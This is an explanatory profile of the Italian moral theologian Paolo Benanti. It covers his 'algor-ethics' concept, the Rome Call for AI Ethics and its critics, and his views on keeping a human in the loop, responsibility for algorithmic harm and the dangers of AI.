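# Paolo Benanti's lectures and interviews on "algor-ethics" and AI governance

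## Who is Paolo Benanti, and where has he spoken about AI?

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian Franciscan friar, priest and moral theologian who works on the ethics of technology. He has advised the Vatican on artificial intelligence (AI) under two popes and sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Since January 2024 he has chaired an Italian government commission that studies AI's effects on journalism and publishing. His best-known contribution is the term "algor-ethics" (*algoretica* in Italian), which means an ethics of algorithms stated so that it can guide how people build and use machines.

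He came to theology from engineering, though accounts differ on how much engineering he had done. He told Tews (2025), in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, "I was an engineer before I joined the order in 1999." But AP's *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024) reports that he left Rome's Sapienza University a year short of an engineering degree, and Benanti's own *Curriculum vitae*, which he updated in June 2022, lists none. The order he joined is the Third Order Regular of St Francis, a Franciscan order smaller than the Order of Friars Minor.

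His theology studies took him from Assisi to the Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuit university in Rome, where he finished a doctorate in 2012. His dissertation was about the cyborg and what happens to the idea of the human body once people can build technology into it. He told Tews that AI was the core of his doctoral studies. The publications in his CV suggest that he turned to AI more gradually, since the early ones deal with neuroscience, human enhancement and bioethics, and the first with "artificial intelligence" in its title is a magazine article from 2016. However, he remembered the faces people made in 2012 when they saw a course on "Theology and AI".

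Benanti lectured at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at LUISS, a private university in Rome, according to the Lucy Family Institute's *RISE AI Conference* page at the University of Notre Dame and the Berkley Center's *Paolo Benanti* profile at Georgetown. Gaggi (2026), in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, a review of Benanti's latest book for the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, confirms the move and adds that he teaches ethics of technology at Seattle University. Some older biographies still place him at the Gregorian. Tews did so in July 2025, as does one of two nearly identical online profiles from the Trento economics festival. The other, Festival dell'Economia's *Paolo Benanti* for 2026, lists LUISS.

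### What "papal adviser" means

Journalists like to call Benanti the Pope's AI adviser, and Italian officials have done the same. He has played the title down. In an interview with Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, he called the idea "a misunderstanding by the media" and described himself as "only a consultant". As he explained it, the Pope appoints a consultant, usually a professor, to help with particular topics. When the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has a specific question, the consultants write documents and discuss them. He added that he does not whisper into the Pope's ear. (The magazine ran this in February 2025 but gave Pope Francis's age as 86 "at the time of the interview", and Francis turned 87 in December 2023, so the conversation is probably about a year older than it looks.)

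Benanti told AP in January 2024 that he helped "better clarify the more technical terms for the Holy Father" when they met, and AP connected this with a 2023 meeting between Pope Francis and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. After Francis died in April 2025, Tews introduced Benanti as an adviser to Pope Leo XIV as well. His day-to-day work for Leo is less clear.

Tews began by asking when Benanti and the Vatican had started to take AI seriously. Benanti objected that "the Vatican and I are two different entities". He dated his own interest to his doctoral studies in 2009 and the Vatican's to its first contacts with large American technology companies in 2016 and 2017. Francis became personally involved in 2019, he said, when he met technology leaders in a private audience. Yet a few minutes after drawing this distinction, Benanti told Tews what "we" had in mind with the Rome Call, a voluntary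 2020 statement of AI principles that the Catholic Church was the first to sign. He speaks for himself but also helps to organise some of what the Church does, so it is worth checking whom he means by "we" each time.

There is some evidence that influence also ran from Benanti to Pope Francis. Heuer's article compares four of Benanti's phrases with lines from the speech on AI that Francis gave to the G7 group of rich democracies in 2024. Two of the pairs prove little, because many Catholic writers have said that technology must respect human dignity and the human person. The other two are harder to attribute to coincidence. Francis spoke of a "techno-human condition", the title of a book Benanti published in 2016, and he used the word "algor-ethics". The speech did include Benanti's vocabulary, but comparing phrases cannot show whether he helped draft it.

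### His public offices

- In 2018 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's academy for bioethics, took him on as a corresponding member with a brief for AI, and Francis made him a full member in February 2021.
- At the end of 2018 Italy's Ministry of Economic Development chose him as one of thirty experts to work on national strategies for AI and blockchain, according to the biography in Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Digital Age* (2020), the programme for a lecture he gave.
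- In November 2019 Francis appointed him a consultor, the formal name for the consultant's role he described to Heuer, to the Pontifical Council for Culture.
- On 26 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced the advisory body on AI in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023); Benanti was one of its 38 experts.
- By then he was also scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation (2023), which promotes the Rome Call.
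- In November 2023 the Italian government put him on a committee of thirteen to help write a new national AI strategy, as AgID (2023), the state's digital agency, announced.
- On 5 January 2024 he became president of the information commission, taking over from the former prime minister Giuliano Amato, who had resigned earlier the same day, according to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024).
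- By April 2025 he also chaired the ethics committee of CENTAI, an Italian AI research institute, as a poster for the Consolato Generale d'Italia Zurigo's *Dialoghi scientifici tra Italia e Svizzera* (2025) shows.

In its call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN secretariat asked for experts to serve "in their personal capacity", so Benanti's seat did not make him a Vatican delegate. The body published its final report in September 2024, but biographies from 2025 and 2026 still list him as a member.

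### The record of his talks and interviews

Benanti's talks and interviews are harder to find and quote than his books. Most are in Italian, and few come with a full text.

The most reliable text of Benanti's spoken remarks comes from the Italian parliament. On 18 January 2024, two weeks into his job at the information commission, he gave evidence to the committee of deputies and senators that oversees RAI, the public broadcaster. The Commissione parlamentare vigilanza Rai (2024) published a verbatim record in Italian, and Agenzia Vista (2024), a video news agency, published footage with a partial transcript, so Italian speakers can check the record against the footage. Benanti also wrote a short Italian text in his own name on the information commission's subject, *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*.

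The most useful single source in English is the Tews podcast. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published it as a "lightly edited and abridged transcript", so an abrupt jump between two answers may be a cut. Benanti rates his spoken English at the top level of the European scale and seems to give such interviews without an interpreter, but Italian occasionally influences his wording. When he spoke to AP of "a machine that is humanizing", he almost certainly meant a machine that is becoming more like a human, which is nearly the opposite of how the phrase reads in English.

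For other talks, little exists beyond a recording. The earliest of these is Benanti's *Algor-Ethics* (2018), which seems to be his only TEDx talk. He gave it at TEDxRoma, a local conference licensed by the American organisation TED, which took place on 26 May at La Nuvola, a Rome convention centre, according to the British Council (2018). The video's two-sentence summary, in English and Italian, proposes a "universal language" that would make moral value intelligible to a machine. The phrase may owe something to the occasion, because the curator, Garito, had built the whole day around the invented international language Esperanto (*Esperanto*, 2018).

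Benanti gave a seminar on "algorethics" to students, faculty and staff at Notre Dame on 7 February 2024. *Visit by Fr. Paolo Benanti, AI advisor to Pope Francis* (Grashorn, 2024) summarizes the seminar and includes one direct quotation, in which Benanti defines the aim of the ethics of technology as giving the various people with a stake in an innovation an active part in decisions about it. Grashorn works in research communications at Notre Dame, and most of the article is about the visit, so readers who want Benanti's argument need to listen to the university's full recording.

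Benanti spoke to a broader audience at the Rimini Meeting, a large Catholic festival of talks and politics held every August. On 24 August 2025 he debated AI and the future of humanity there with the sociologist Sergio Belardinelli and the computer scientists Nello Cristianini and Fabio Mercorio. Radio Radicale's *Meeting di Rimini 2025* (2025) is a recording of the whole debate, in Italian. In January 2026 he spoke at DLD Munich, a technology conference, in a session on people who turn to AI with questions about the meaning of life. The session is available on video. DLD's *Paolo Benanti* page lists the other speakers as the entrepreneur Joanna Shields and Mustafa Y. Ali, of the Global Network of Religions for Children.

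Television has probably given him his largest audiences. From 11 January 2025, the Italian bishops' channel TV2000 broadcast *Algoretica* on Saturday afternoons, a series he wrote and presented with the journalist Monica Mondo, with studio guests and two robots. That month RAI also showed *Intelligenze*, three programmes on health, work and the environment that Benanti wrote and hosted. Ruffilli (2025), previewing both series in the newspaper *La Stampa*, reported that Benanti meant *Intelligenze* as a modern counterpart to the trial of Galileo, with the Church this time wanting to join the discussion of a new technology.

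Other appearances are publicly documented only by a poster, a programme or a speaker's biography. One is the University of Glasgow's *Cardinal Winning Lecture 2022* (2022), which he gave on 19 November 2022 for a foundation that trains Catholic teachers, on what AI means for education. Others are a return to Notre Dame for its RISE AI conference in 2025, a free public talk in Italian on art and culture in Zurich on 1 April 2025, and a technology summit in Singapore in May 2026, for which Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Paolo Benanti* page has a short profile. These sources show that he was on the programme and roughly what the subject was. A lecture in Urbino is slightly better documented, because the local paper Il Nuovo Amico reported that the room was packed and that he traced the history of AI from its military beginnings to civilian use.

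Translations need more caution. Luisa Rabolini's Portuguese translation of Ruffilli's article is good enough for his meaning, but an English quotation from it would be a translation of a translation. A Portuguese version of a report by AICA (2024), an Argentine Catholic news agency, puts the initials of the Friars Minor after Benanti's name, although he belongs to a different religious order.

The most misleading report is in German. *KI-Berater des Papstes*, published by the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress on 20 September 2026, has a subheading saying, in effect, that Benanti sees the greatest danger in regulating the new technology. This makes him look like an opponent of regulation, but in the article itself he argues for limits on new technologies and says the problem lies in *how* people regulate technology. Kathpress got the quotation from a second agency, which took it from an interview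 in the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, and an editor dropped the "how" somewhere along the way. Only the Italian record and the English interviews are reliable enough to establish his exact position on anything contested.

### Algorithms, machine learning, black boxes and governance

An algorithm is a list of steps that turns an input into an output. Long division is one, and so is a bank's rule for scoring loan applications. In traditional software, a programmer writes the steps, and someone who can read the code can find out why the program produced a given result.

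Machine learning works differently, as an example Benanti gave Tews shows. A coffee roastery wants to pick out beans that might have mould. Engineers label pictures of good and bad beans and feed them to a program with many adjustable numbers, without writing down what mould looks like. At first the program's predictions are poor. After each round, a training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, until the program also does well on beans it has never processed before. It can then predict that a particular bean is probably mouldy. Benanti's point was that an emergency room could use the same technology to choose which patients to treat. The mathematics would hardly change, but a mistake would be far more serious.

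Chatbots such as ChatGPT use machine learning to generate text. The program assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), picks one, and repeats. Benanti has this process in mind when he calls ChatGPT "a kind of stochastic amplifier of words" in Seattle University's *Leadership Around Tech and Ethics*. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. The phrase fairly describes how ChatGPT produces text, but it doesn't cover how often the text is true or how hard a problem the system can solve.

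A black box is a system whose results can be observed but not explained by looking inside it. The coffee sorter is a small example. An engineer can inspect every number in it, but none of them stands for "brown spot, reject". People also use the term for software that a company keeps secret. That is a different problem, because a court could order the company to show its code but could not make a million numbers intelligible.

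AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements people use to decide what AI may do, who checks it and who is responsible for the damage it causes. Benanti uses the term more broadly than most lawyers would. He told AP that the problem with AI is one of governance, and described the role of ethics as "finding the right level of use inside a social context". By that definition, a roastery and a hospital could buy the same software and still need different rules for it.

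## What does he mean by algor-ethics, and can it be built into machines?

Benanti uses "algor-ethics" in two main senses and seldom makes clear which he means. The first is a language for writing moral values in a form that a machine can process. The second is a field of study in which people examine algorithms for bias and transparency and work out who is accountable for the results. People already do this kind of study, often called auditing, but nobody has produced the language.

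The word dates from 2018, when Benanti used it in the title of a book, *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* ("Oracles: between algor-ethics and algocracy"). Algocracy is rule by algorithm, in which automated systems make decisions that people or institutions used to make. The book probably grew out of a lecture series on AI, also called *Oracoli*, designed by the publisher Luca Sossella. One of the organisers describes the series in *Oracles*, a QMUL blog page. In the same year Benanti published *Le macchine sapienti*, which Calì, in *Algoritmi e processo decisionale*, calls the first Italian monograph devoted almost entirely to the ethics of intelligent machines.

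Benanti's TEDxRoma talk that May was about the language, and he was more specific about it in an interview from around 2019, SIR's *Artificial intelligence. Paolo Benanti*. He told the Italian Catholic news agency that algor-ethics would have to include "tables of values, principles and norms translated into the language of machines". He reasoned that the values behind a machine's decisions are numerical, so an ethical value has to become something the machine can calculate with. He made the same point in a podcast summarized in Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, arguing that if a machine can refuse someone a loan or affect a trial, the moral law has to be "computable". In an interview with *La Stampa*, which the Brazilian institute IHU (2020) published in Portuguese, he named justice, fairness and solidarity as the values he wanted to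 transfer to machines.

Algor-ethics appears most clearly as a field of study in the university's description of Benanti's 2024 Notre Dame lecture. ThinkND's *Algorethics* defines it as "a study dedicated to assessing the ethical implications of technologies" and lists data bias, transparency and accountability as its topics. Most of the lecture fits that description. But in the last few minutes, according to the automatic transcript in ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, Benanti returned to the idea of algor-ethics as a language and called it a new chapter of ethics that people must write and the machine must execute.

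Benanti and others also use the word more loosely. In *Algorethics*, a speech to a religious forum in Bali held alongside the G20, Benanti (2022) applied it to the six principles of the Rome Call. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Metaverso e intelligenza artificiale* defines it as the ethical development of AI, and a book review reproduced by the publisher Laterza treats it as his new name for the whole ethics of technology. His aim was broader still in a January 2023 address at the Vatican, which he later published as a paper on the urgency of algor-ethics. He argued that checking that engineers have built a machine properly is not enough, because knowing how a car's brakes work does not tell the driver where to go.

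Benanti may not believe in the language at all. A contributor to an Italian technology policy mailing list reports, in Nexa's *padre Benanti sostituisce Amato alla commissione algoritmi*, that politicians take algor-ethics to mean giving algorithms an ethics, although Benanti writes that this cannot be done. When the contributor told him that people misunderstood him, Benanti supposedly threw up his hands and said he would have to write another book. This is hearsay and hard to reconcile with the "tables of values", but it would explain why he has never published such a table.

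### Why values should enter the design

Benanti's argument starts from a 1980 essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. According to ThinkND's transcript, the New York planner Robert Moses built bridges over a Long Island parkway about two feet lower than standard so that buses could not use the road. Only people with cars could then get to Jones Beach, which at the time mostly meant the white middle class. Benanti acknowledged that critics question whether this was Moses's motive, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the low bridges would block buses either way.

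From this he concludes that no technology is neutral, because each one imposes "a form of order" and moves power from some people to others. He gave Tews the milder example of a metro station, whose location determines who can easily take the train. He then argues that because algorithms now make, or nearly make, decisions about job offers, loans and criminal cases, their designers are already building in an order and should build in the right values. Since machines work with numbers while lawyers and theologians work with words, the two sides need a common language. Benanti (2020) drew on Wittgenstein to argue that if the limits of our language are the limits of our world, people must extend their ethical language into the machines or be shut out of the machines' world.

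The first two steps are convincing, but the step from them to a common language is weaker. People can correct a low bridge by raising it or running a train to the beach, and a bank can drop a scoring program or let applicants appeal to a person. None of these fixes requires a language for machines. Winner's bridges are a good reason to study who gains and loses from a technology, but such a language is necessary only where a machine has to act before anyone can step in.

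Benanti also needs a standard for judging what such a study turns up, and for this he separates innovation from development. Innovation is technological progress of any kind. Development, as he told SIR, is innovation directed at the common good as Catholic social teaching understands it. Benanti (2020), in a blog post from that August, listed five qualities that development should have:

- global, meaning for all women and men;
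- integral, for the whole of each person;
- plural, respecting different cultures;
- fruitful for later generations;
- gentle towards the earth and other species.

Benanti was commenting on work by the DeepMind researcher Shakir Mohamed and two colleagues, who traced colonial patterns in AI, such as the cheap data work that American and British companies send to Kenya, India and the Philippines. By his standard, an AI system that depends on such work could be a great innovation and still not count as development.

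His most practical list of design requirements is older than the word. In October 2017, in an article on work for the journal *Oikonomia*, Benanti started from the medical rule "first, do no harm" and added four things that a robot would have to learn before it could work alongside people:

- **Intuition.** The robot should work out what a person is trying to do, as a passer-by does on seeing someone with an armful of parcels.
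- **Intelligibility.** People nearby should be able to tell what the robot is about to do, even if a more efficient movement would be harder to read.
- **Adaptability.** The robot should adjust to the person as well as the surroundings. A self-driving car that one passenger finds maddeningly slow may terrify another.
- **Adequate goals.** A robot vacuum cleaner should not collect as much dust as possible when the people in the room need it to stop. Benanti called this "artificial humility".

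Engineers could build in each of these and test for it, at least in a particular workplace. Benanti wanted independent bodies to certify them using their own algorithms, much as European rules already require safety checks on machinery. In the SIR interview he also said designers should build a kind of uncertainty into the machine, so that it refers doubtful cases to a person. That is feasible too, since a program that sorts loan applications can pass one to a clerk whenever its confidence drops below a set level.

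### The self-driving car

In January 2026 Benanti gave the Catholic magazine Omnes an example that tests these ideas further. Engineers collect data on how people drive in Madrid and use them to train a self-driving car. The program learns a "systematic preference" for stopping at red lights, which everyone wants. But drivers notice children later than adults, because children are harder to see, so the program might also learn to brake less for children. Benanti added that something similar could happen at night with dark-skinned people.

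Some invented figures show how this could go wrong. Suppose that drivers in the data, travelling at 50 km/h, start braking 20 metres from an adult and 15 metres from a child. On a dry road a car might need 14 metres to stop, so nobody gets hurt and the data shows no sign of danger. On a wet road it might need 19 metres, so a car that copied these drivers would stop just short of the adult but hit the child at about 23 km/h. The program would have copied habits that came partly from the drivers' poor view, even though the car's own sensors may have detected the child much earlier.

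The Rome Call's principle of impartiality rules out bias, but Benanti points out that stopping at red lights is also a bias in the statistical sense, so the engineer has to decide which biases to keep. Equal treatment isn't enough either, because a car that braked at 15 metres for everybody would be impartial but more dangerous. "First, do no harm" is a more useful guide to what to change. It would justify adding better examples of braking for children, penalizing near misses heavily during training, or writing a fixed rule that the car must brake early for any person in its path.

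Each of these has a drawback. A car that brakes early for anything child-sized will sometimes brake for a dustbin and may be hit from behind. Someone has to decide how many false stops are acceptable for each collision avoided. A real "table of values" would need that number, which Benanti has not supplied. The uncertainty he wants built into machines would not help much, since the program may assign high confidence to a pattern it has processed thousands of times, and no passenger could answer a question in the second or so available.

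Algor-ethics is more useful to the engineer as a field of study. The engineer would measure stopping distances separately for adults and children, by day and by night, and delay the car's release if the differences were dangerous. Chatbots have made the language problem somewhat easier since 2018, because developers can now write a principle in ordinary English and use it in training. But a principle such as "protect children" still does not specify a braking distance. Benanti also asked whether the owner (who is not driving), the manufacturer or the software engineer should be responsible for an accident, and said only that the question was very complex.

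### The Rome Call

The Rome Call is the nearest thing to an agreed list of algor-ethical values. Its current wording, on the Rome Call website, has six principles:

- **Transparency:** everyone must be able to understand AI systems.
- **Inclusion:** systems must not discriminate, because every human being has equal dignity.
- **Accountability:** someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.
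- **Impartiality:** systems must not follow or create biases.
- **Reliability:** AI must be reliable.
- **Security and privacy:** systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

The first signatories, on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) also names David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, as a signatory, but Benanti says Sassoli attended and praised the initiative without signing. Benanti told Tews that the organisers chose "Rome" over "Vatican" for the name because they wanted something non-denominational that could be "minimally acceptable to everyone".

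Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Call at a Vatican ceremony on 10 January 2023. L'Osservatore Romano (2023) names Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah among those whom Pope Francis greeted. More religious leaders signed in July 2024 in Hiroshima, where an atomic bomb had shown the destruction a new technology could cause. Benanti says that 21 religions have signed and that most of the world's religious people belong to them. These figures measure the Call's reach, but a leader's signature is little evidence of what believers think of AI or whether they have heard of the document.

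Benanti calls all this a "cultural movement". He told Tews that the Call will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more, and admitted that making it operational is a very different task. In 2020 he said its promoters had avoided a directly normative text because they wanted companies, governments and institutions to share responsibility. He seems to have expected much of the pressure to come from inside the companies. In the *La Stampa* interview he said that engineers kept asking for a purpose beyond profit, and that some of Google's best researchers had resigned over sales to the military.

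### Critics and replies

Kahn objected that the principles were too vague to apply. The 2020 text, reproduced in Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, required AI systems to be explainable "in principle". Kahn asked whether that meant explainable to their creators, their users or the people they affect, and pointed out that researchers disagree about how to measure reliability. The current wording answers the question about transparency by requiring systems to be understandable "to all". But taken literally, this would rule out most machine learning, including the harmless program that sorts Benanti's coffee beans. In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020), Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said that "specificity is critical" for tackling the harm these systems could do. Axios also reported her view that technology companies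 need binding, detailed policies.

Before the Rome Call existed, Benanti (2019) discussed a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines in which five principles recurred: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them. The Rome Call repeats most of that list, so its principles were already familiar when Microsoft and IBM signed it.

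Disagreement about values is a deeper problem than vague wording. In *Macchinazioni*, the legal philosopher Amato asks whether algor-ethics and similar ideas bring back natural law, the doctrine that some moral principles hold for everyone whatever a country's laws say. Benanti starts from the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on equal freedom and dignity, which he treats as a kind of universal grammar. This is a reasonable answer for general principles, and the range of religions that have signed the Rome Call supports it. But it doesn't help with the braking distance, because people who agree completely about a child's dignity can still disagree about how many false stops to accept.

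Some Catholics now want more than an ethics of AI. Settimana News' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) credits algor-ethics with bringing AI into Church debate early, but says Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical begins a new phase. USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* quotes the pope as saying that ethics has to rest on an account of what a human being is. Benanti would probably agree, given his 2023 remarks about brakes and destinations.

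The most damaging criticism is that signing the Call doesn't require a company to change anything. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) objected that Microsoft's own code already contained these values, and that the Call set no limits on high-risk uses such as facial recognition. IBM says the six principles also appear in its Principles for Trust and Transparency. In *L'etica come specchietto per le allodole*, the philosopher Tafani (2023) describes AI ethics in general as advertising that protects companies' business model.

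The technology writer Marco Fioretti welcomed the Call but asked, in Zona-M's *Vatican calls for ethics* (2020), why large companies and institutions took part when the weak and underprivileged did not. He also wanted people to discuss whether to use AI at all in some cases. Benanti had shown sympathy for that view in 2019, when he praised a study that criticized AI ethics for leaving out the option of refusing a system. Benanti's reply to the charge that signing requires no sacrifice is essentially that the Call is a beginning and was never meant to work like a law. That is fair, but he himself warned in 2017 that ethical proposals without a political structure behind them risk being *flatus vocis*, empty words.

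The companies' interest in the project doesn't prove bad faith. In a book quoted by Omnes, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then head of the Pontifical Academy for Life, recalls that the Call began with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who confided that he needed a "soul supplement". Smith may well have meant it, but in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) he said that signing "affirms our commitment", which is what a company would say if it expected to carry on as before.

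There is little evidence that signing the Rome Call changed what anyone did. On its first anniversary, FAO's director-general, Qu Dongyu, said that the organisation used "ethical AI" in its work and was fully committed to the Call, but this statement of support doesn't show that signing changed anything. The best candidates among the companies are IBM and Microsoft. In June 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police without a national law. However, both acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and Amazon, which had not signed the Call, announced a one-year pause on police use of its own system in the same week. Public pressure explains all three decisions better than the Call does.

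## How should people oversee AI, and which dangers worry him?

Benanti's basic answer is to keep a human in the loop, a phrase he used as the title of his 2022 book, *Human in the Loop*. Engineers use it to mean that a person must take part in a machine's decision, or approve it, before it takes effect. If a bank's program recommends refusing a loan, for example, a clerk must agree before the loan is refused, rather than learn of the refusal from a report at the end of the week.

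In the book, Benanti asks what would happen to people and society if AI became as invisible as water. He argues that a program can find correlations in more data than anyone could read, but that it doesn't understand them or consider whether acting on them is right. Some of the correlations are accidental. So he wants people to ask about the data as well as the result: why someone collected it, who paid for it, and whether the people in it consented and can still withdraw.

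Medicine has a well-known case of a misleading correlation. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had sent the asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to choose whom to send home would have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients. The researchers caught the mistake because the program's rules were readable. They also had a more accurate black box, but decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it might have learned.

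### Coffee beans and emergency patients

Benanti uses his coffee-sorting program to ask where people can safely rely on a black box. As he explained more fully to Omnes, coffee companies used to pick out mouldy beans by hand, because a single one spoils the taste of the rest. The worst the program can do is throw away some good beans, which may still be cheaper than paying people to sort them. In an emergency room, a black box would be choosing which patient goes in first.

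Suppose the program wrongly rejects two good beans in every hundred. The roastery loses 2% of its good coffee and can decide whether the saving in wages is worth it. If the hospital's version wrongly puts two patients in every hundred at the back of the queue, and 200 people come in each day, it makes four mistakes a day, any of which might kill someone. The roastery can also let fewer bad beans through by making the program stricter and wasting more good ones, but the hospital can't do the same because moving one patient up the queue moves another down.

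Benanti concluded that the problem is where an algorithm is used "within the social structure", not the algorithm itself. He told Tews that this confuses engineers, who are used to standards. An electrical plug is made to one standard for many uses, but with AI people have to judge "the plug in context". This implies that a system's place in society determines what it may decide.

The code matters too. Benanti told Omnes that some algorithms are easy to explain, and asked whether every type is suitable for every function. The setting determines how much explanation people need, but to get it they need an algorithm that can be explained. An emergency room might reasonably use a scoring rule that its doctors can read but refuse a black box. The economist Massimo Lapucci, who sat on a panel with Benanti at the Trento economics festival, applied the same idea to credit scoring. According to Biondi's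 *Ai, train the man or productivity will not increase*, Lapucci said that credit-scoring models must be understandable and open to monitoring.

Hiring is a harder case. For the employer, a hiring program is much like the bean sorter. If it rejects a good applicant, the company hires another one and never notices. But the rejected applicant may go months without work, and if many employers buy the same program, all of them may reject that person. Benanti made a similar point about scale in a *La Stampa* interview with Santolini (2024), saying that an algorithm never gets tired, so it can go on repeating choices that increase inequality.

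A regulator following Benanti's rule would have to consider the harm to the applicant, and probably couldn't treat all hiring software alike. A program that schedules interviews needs little oversight. One that ranks applicants should give reasons a recruiter can check, and someone should test it regularly for discrimination. A program that rejects people before anyone has read their applications is closer to the emergency room example. The regulator could also ask employers to have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications, much as a roaster can examine a handful of discarded beans. Otherwise recruiters would see only the applicants the program let through.

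The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. It lists recruitment and emergency triage as high-risk uses, but can exempt software that does only a narrow procedural task.

### Does the person in the loop really decide?

All this depends on people overruling the machine when it is wrong, and often they don't. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

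Doctors do it as well. In another 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial shows that many of them failed to catch the errors, but it was small and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone.

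Benanti is aware that people defer to machines. He told Heuer that treating a machine as an oracle is "a religious approach", and that idols arise when people follow a machine's solution without being able to understand it. In an undated talk reported by Media2000, he pointed out that a person can say "I do not know", while Google always replies. The remedy he proposed to Heuer was to educate the public. The Pakistani trial casts doubt on that remedy, because all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. It raises the same doubt about the AI Act, which relies partly on making human overseers aware that they may trust the system too much.

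His other statements suggest a better reply. He described algor-ethics to Santolini as letting citizens open the black box, see what power they are handing to algorithms and discuss it democratically. *The dignity of man in the face of machines*, the Pirelli Foundation's review of a short book he published in 2025, likewise describes making AI a tool again as a task for the community that individuals can't manage alone. On this view, the person reviewing a program's output is only one part of oversight. A recruiter who reads five applications can't tell whether a program favours white candidates, but an auditor who compares 5,000 results can, and can press the company to stop using it.

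An audit comes too late to help a patient the program has already ranked wrongly. To correct the mistake soon enough, a nurse would probably have to examine the patient before looking at the ranking, and have the time and authority to change it.

### The cognitive right

In the talk reported by Media2000, Benanti also asked whether his finger controls his smartphone or its notifications control him. If the notifications control him, a human is still in the loop, but as the one being controlled.

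As a remedy, Benanti suggested to Tews that people might need a "cognitive right" to know when they are dealing with a machine that tends to influence their behaviour. He reasoned that human dignity includes being able to set the course of one's own life. AI is good at predicting what people will do, and it also changes what they do each time a streaming service suggests a film.

Benanti doesn't think this influence is always bad. He approves of a system that helps patients keep to their treatment, since many older people take several medicines a day and diabetics who forget their insulin can become seriously ill. He compared it to a smartwatch that pushes its owner to exercise. He was more worried about systems that influence where someone lives or works, and said the effect there becomes "much more intense".

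The contrast seems to depend more on who chose the goal than on the subject. The diabetic wants to take the insulin, knows what the reminder is for and can switch it off. Someone looking for a flat may have no idea that a website is steering them towards the landlords who pay it most. The insulin example would also look different if an insurer ran the app and raised the patient's premium after every missed dose. A useful notice would need to tell people what the system is designed to get them to do, and for whose benefit. The AI Act's requirement that people know when they are talking to a chatbot doesn't go that far.

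Even a good notice might not be enough, since most people know that companies design phone apps to hold their attention and pick up the phone anyway. Benanti went further in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an essay that had appeared in the newsletter *Transformer* by December 2025. He warned against designs that encourage addiction and delusion, and called for "the fundamental right of humans to live free of AI". This right would be much harder to guarantee than a notice. A patient, for example, could hardly exercise it in a hospital that had no way of ordering the queue without AI.

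### Who is responsible for harm?

Machine learning makes it hard to trace a harmful result to a person. As Benanti told Omnes, "there is no mind determining the steps", only a machine extracting patterns from more data than any person could check. In his example of a self-driving car that hits a child, everyone he named as possibly responsible could truthfully say they neither chose nor knew about the pattern that caused the collision.

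He is firmer in the *Transformer* essay, where he writes that only humans have moral and legal agency, so AI systems must never have rights, and responsibility must rest with the developers, corporations and governments that create them. He says technologists must not "hide behind the 'black box'". This is compatible with what he told Omnes if responsibility comes from the decision to release or use a system. Whoever chose to sell the car without being able to explain its behaviour would then be responsible for its bad habit, even though nobody chose that habit.

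The principle still doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame. Suppose the emergency room's program ranks a patient too low, a tired nurse approves the ranking and the patient dies. The developer, the hospital and the nurse all played a part. The nurse is the easiest to blame, as the human in the loop, but had the least control over how the system worked. Benanti's emphasis on developers and institutions would at least stop the hospital from using the nurse's signature as its whole defence.

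He also thinks the law is inconsistent. He complained to Omnes that an editor can end up in court over a newspaper article, while the algorithm that chooses what people read on a social network "is free of everything".

### The dangers he ranks highest

Benanti has no fixed ranking of AI's dangers. He comes closest to giving one in the interview with Heuer, published in February 2025 but probably held about a year earlier, when Heuer asked him for the biggest and potentially existential risks. Benanti replied that AI, like the first club a human picked up, can be a tool or a weapon, depending on culture. He added that culture comes from language, so anyone who can "hack language" can also hack people's knowledge and core beliefs.

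Benanti saw "the major risk" in the way AI presents knowledge. People used to keep engineering, science and other subjects apart, but an AI system mixes everything together and the user has to trust the answer. Each generation passes its knowledge on to the next, and he feared that a badly designed system in that chain could change how people understand themselves, manipulating them on a very large scale even if nobody intended it.

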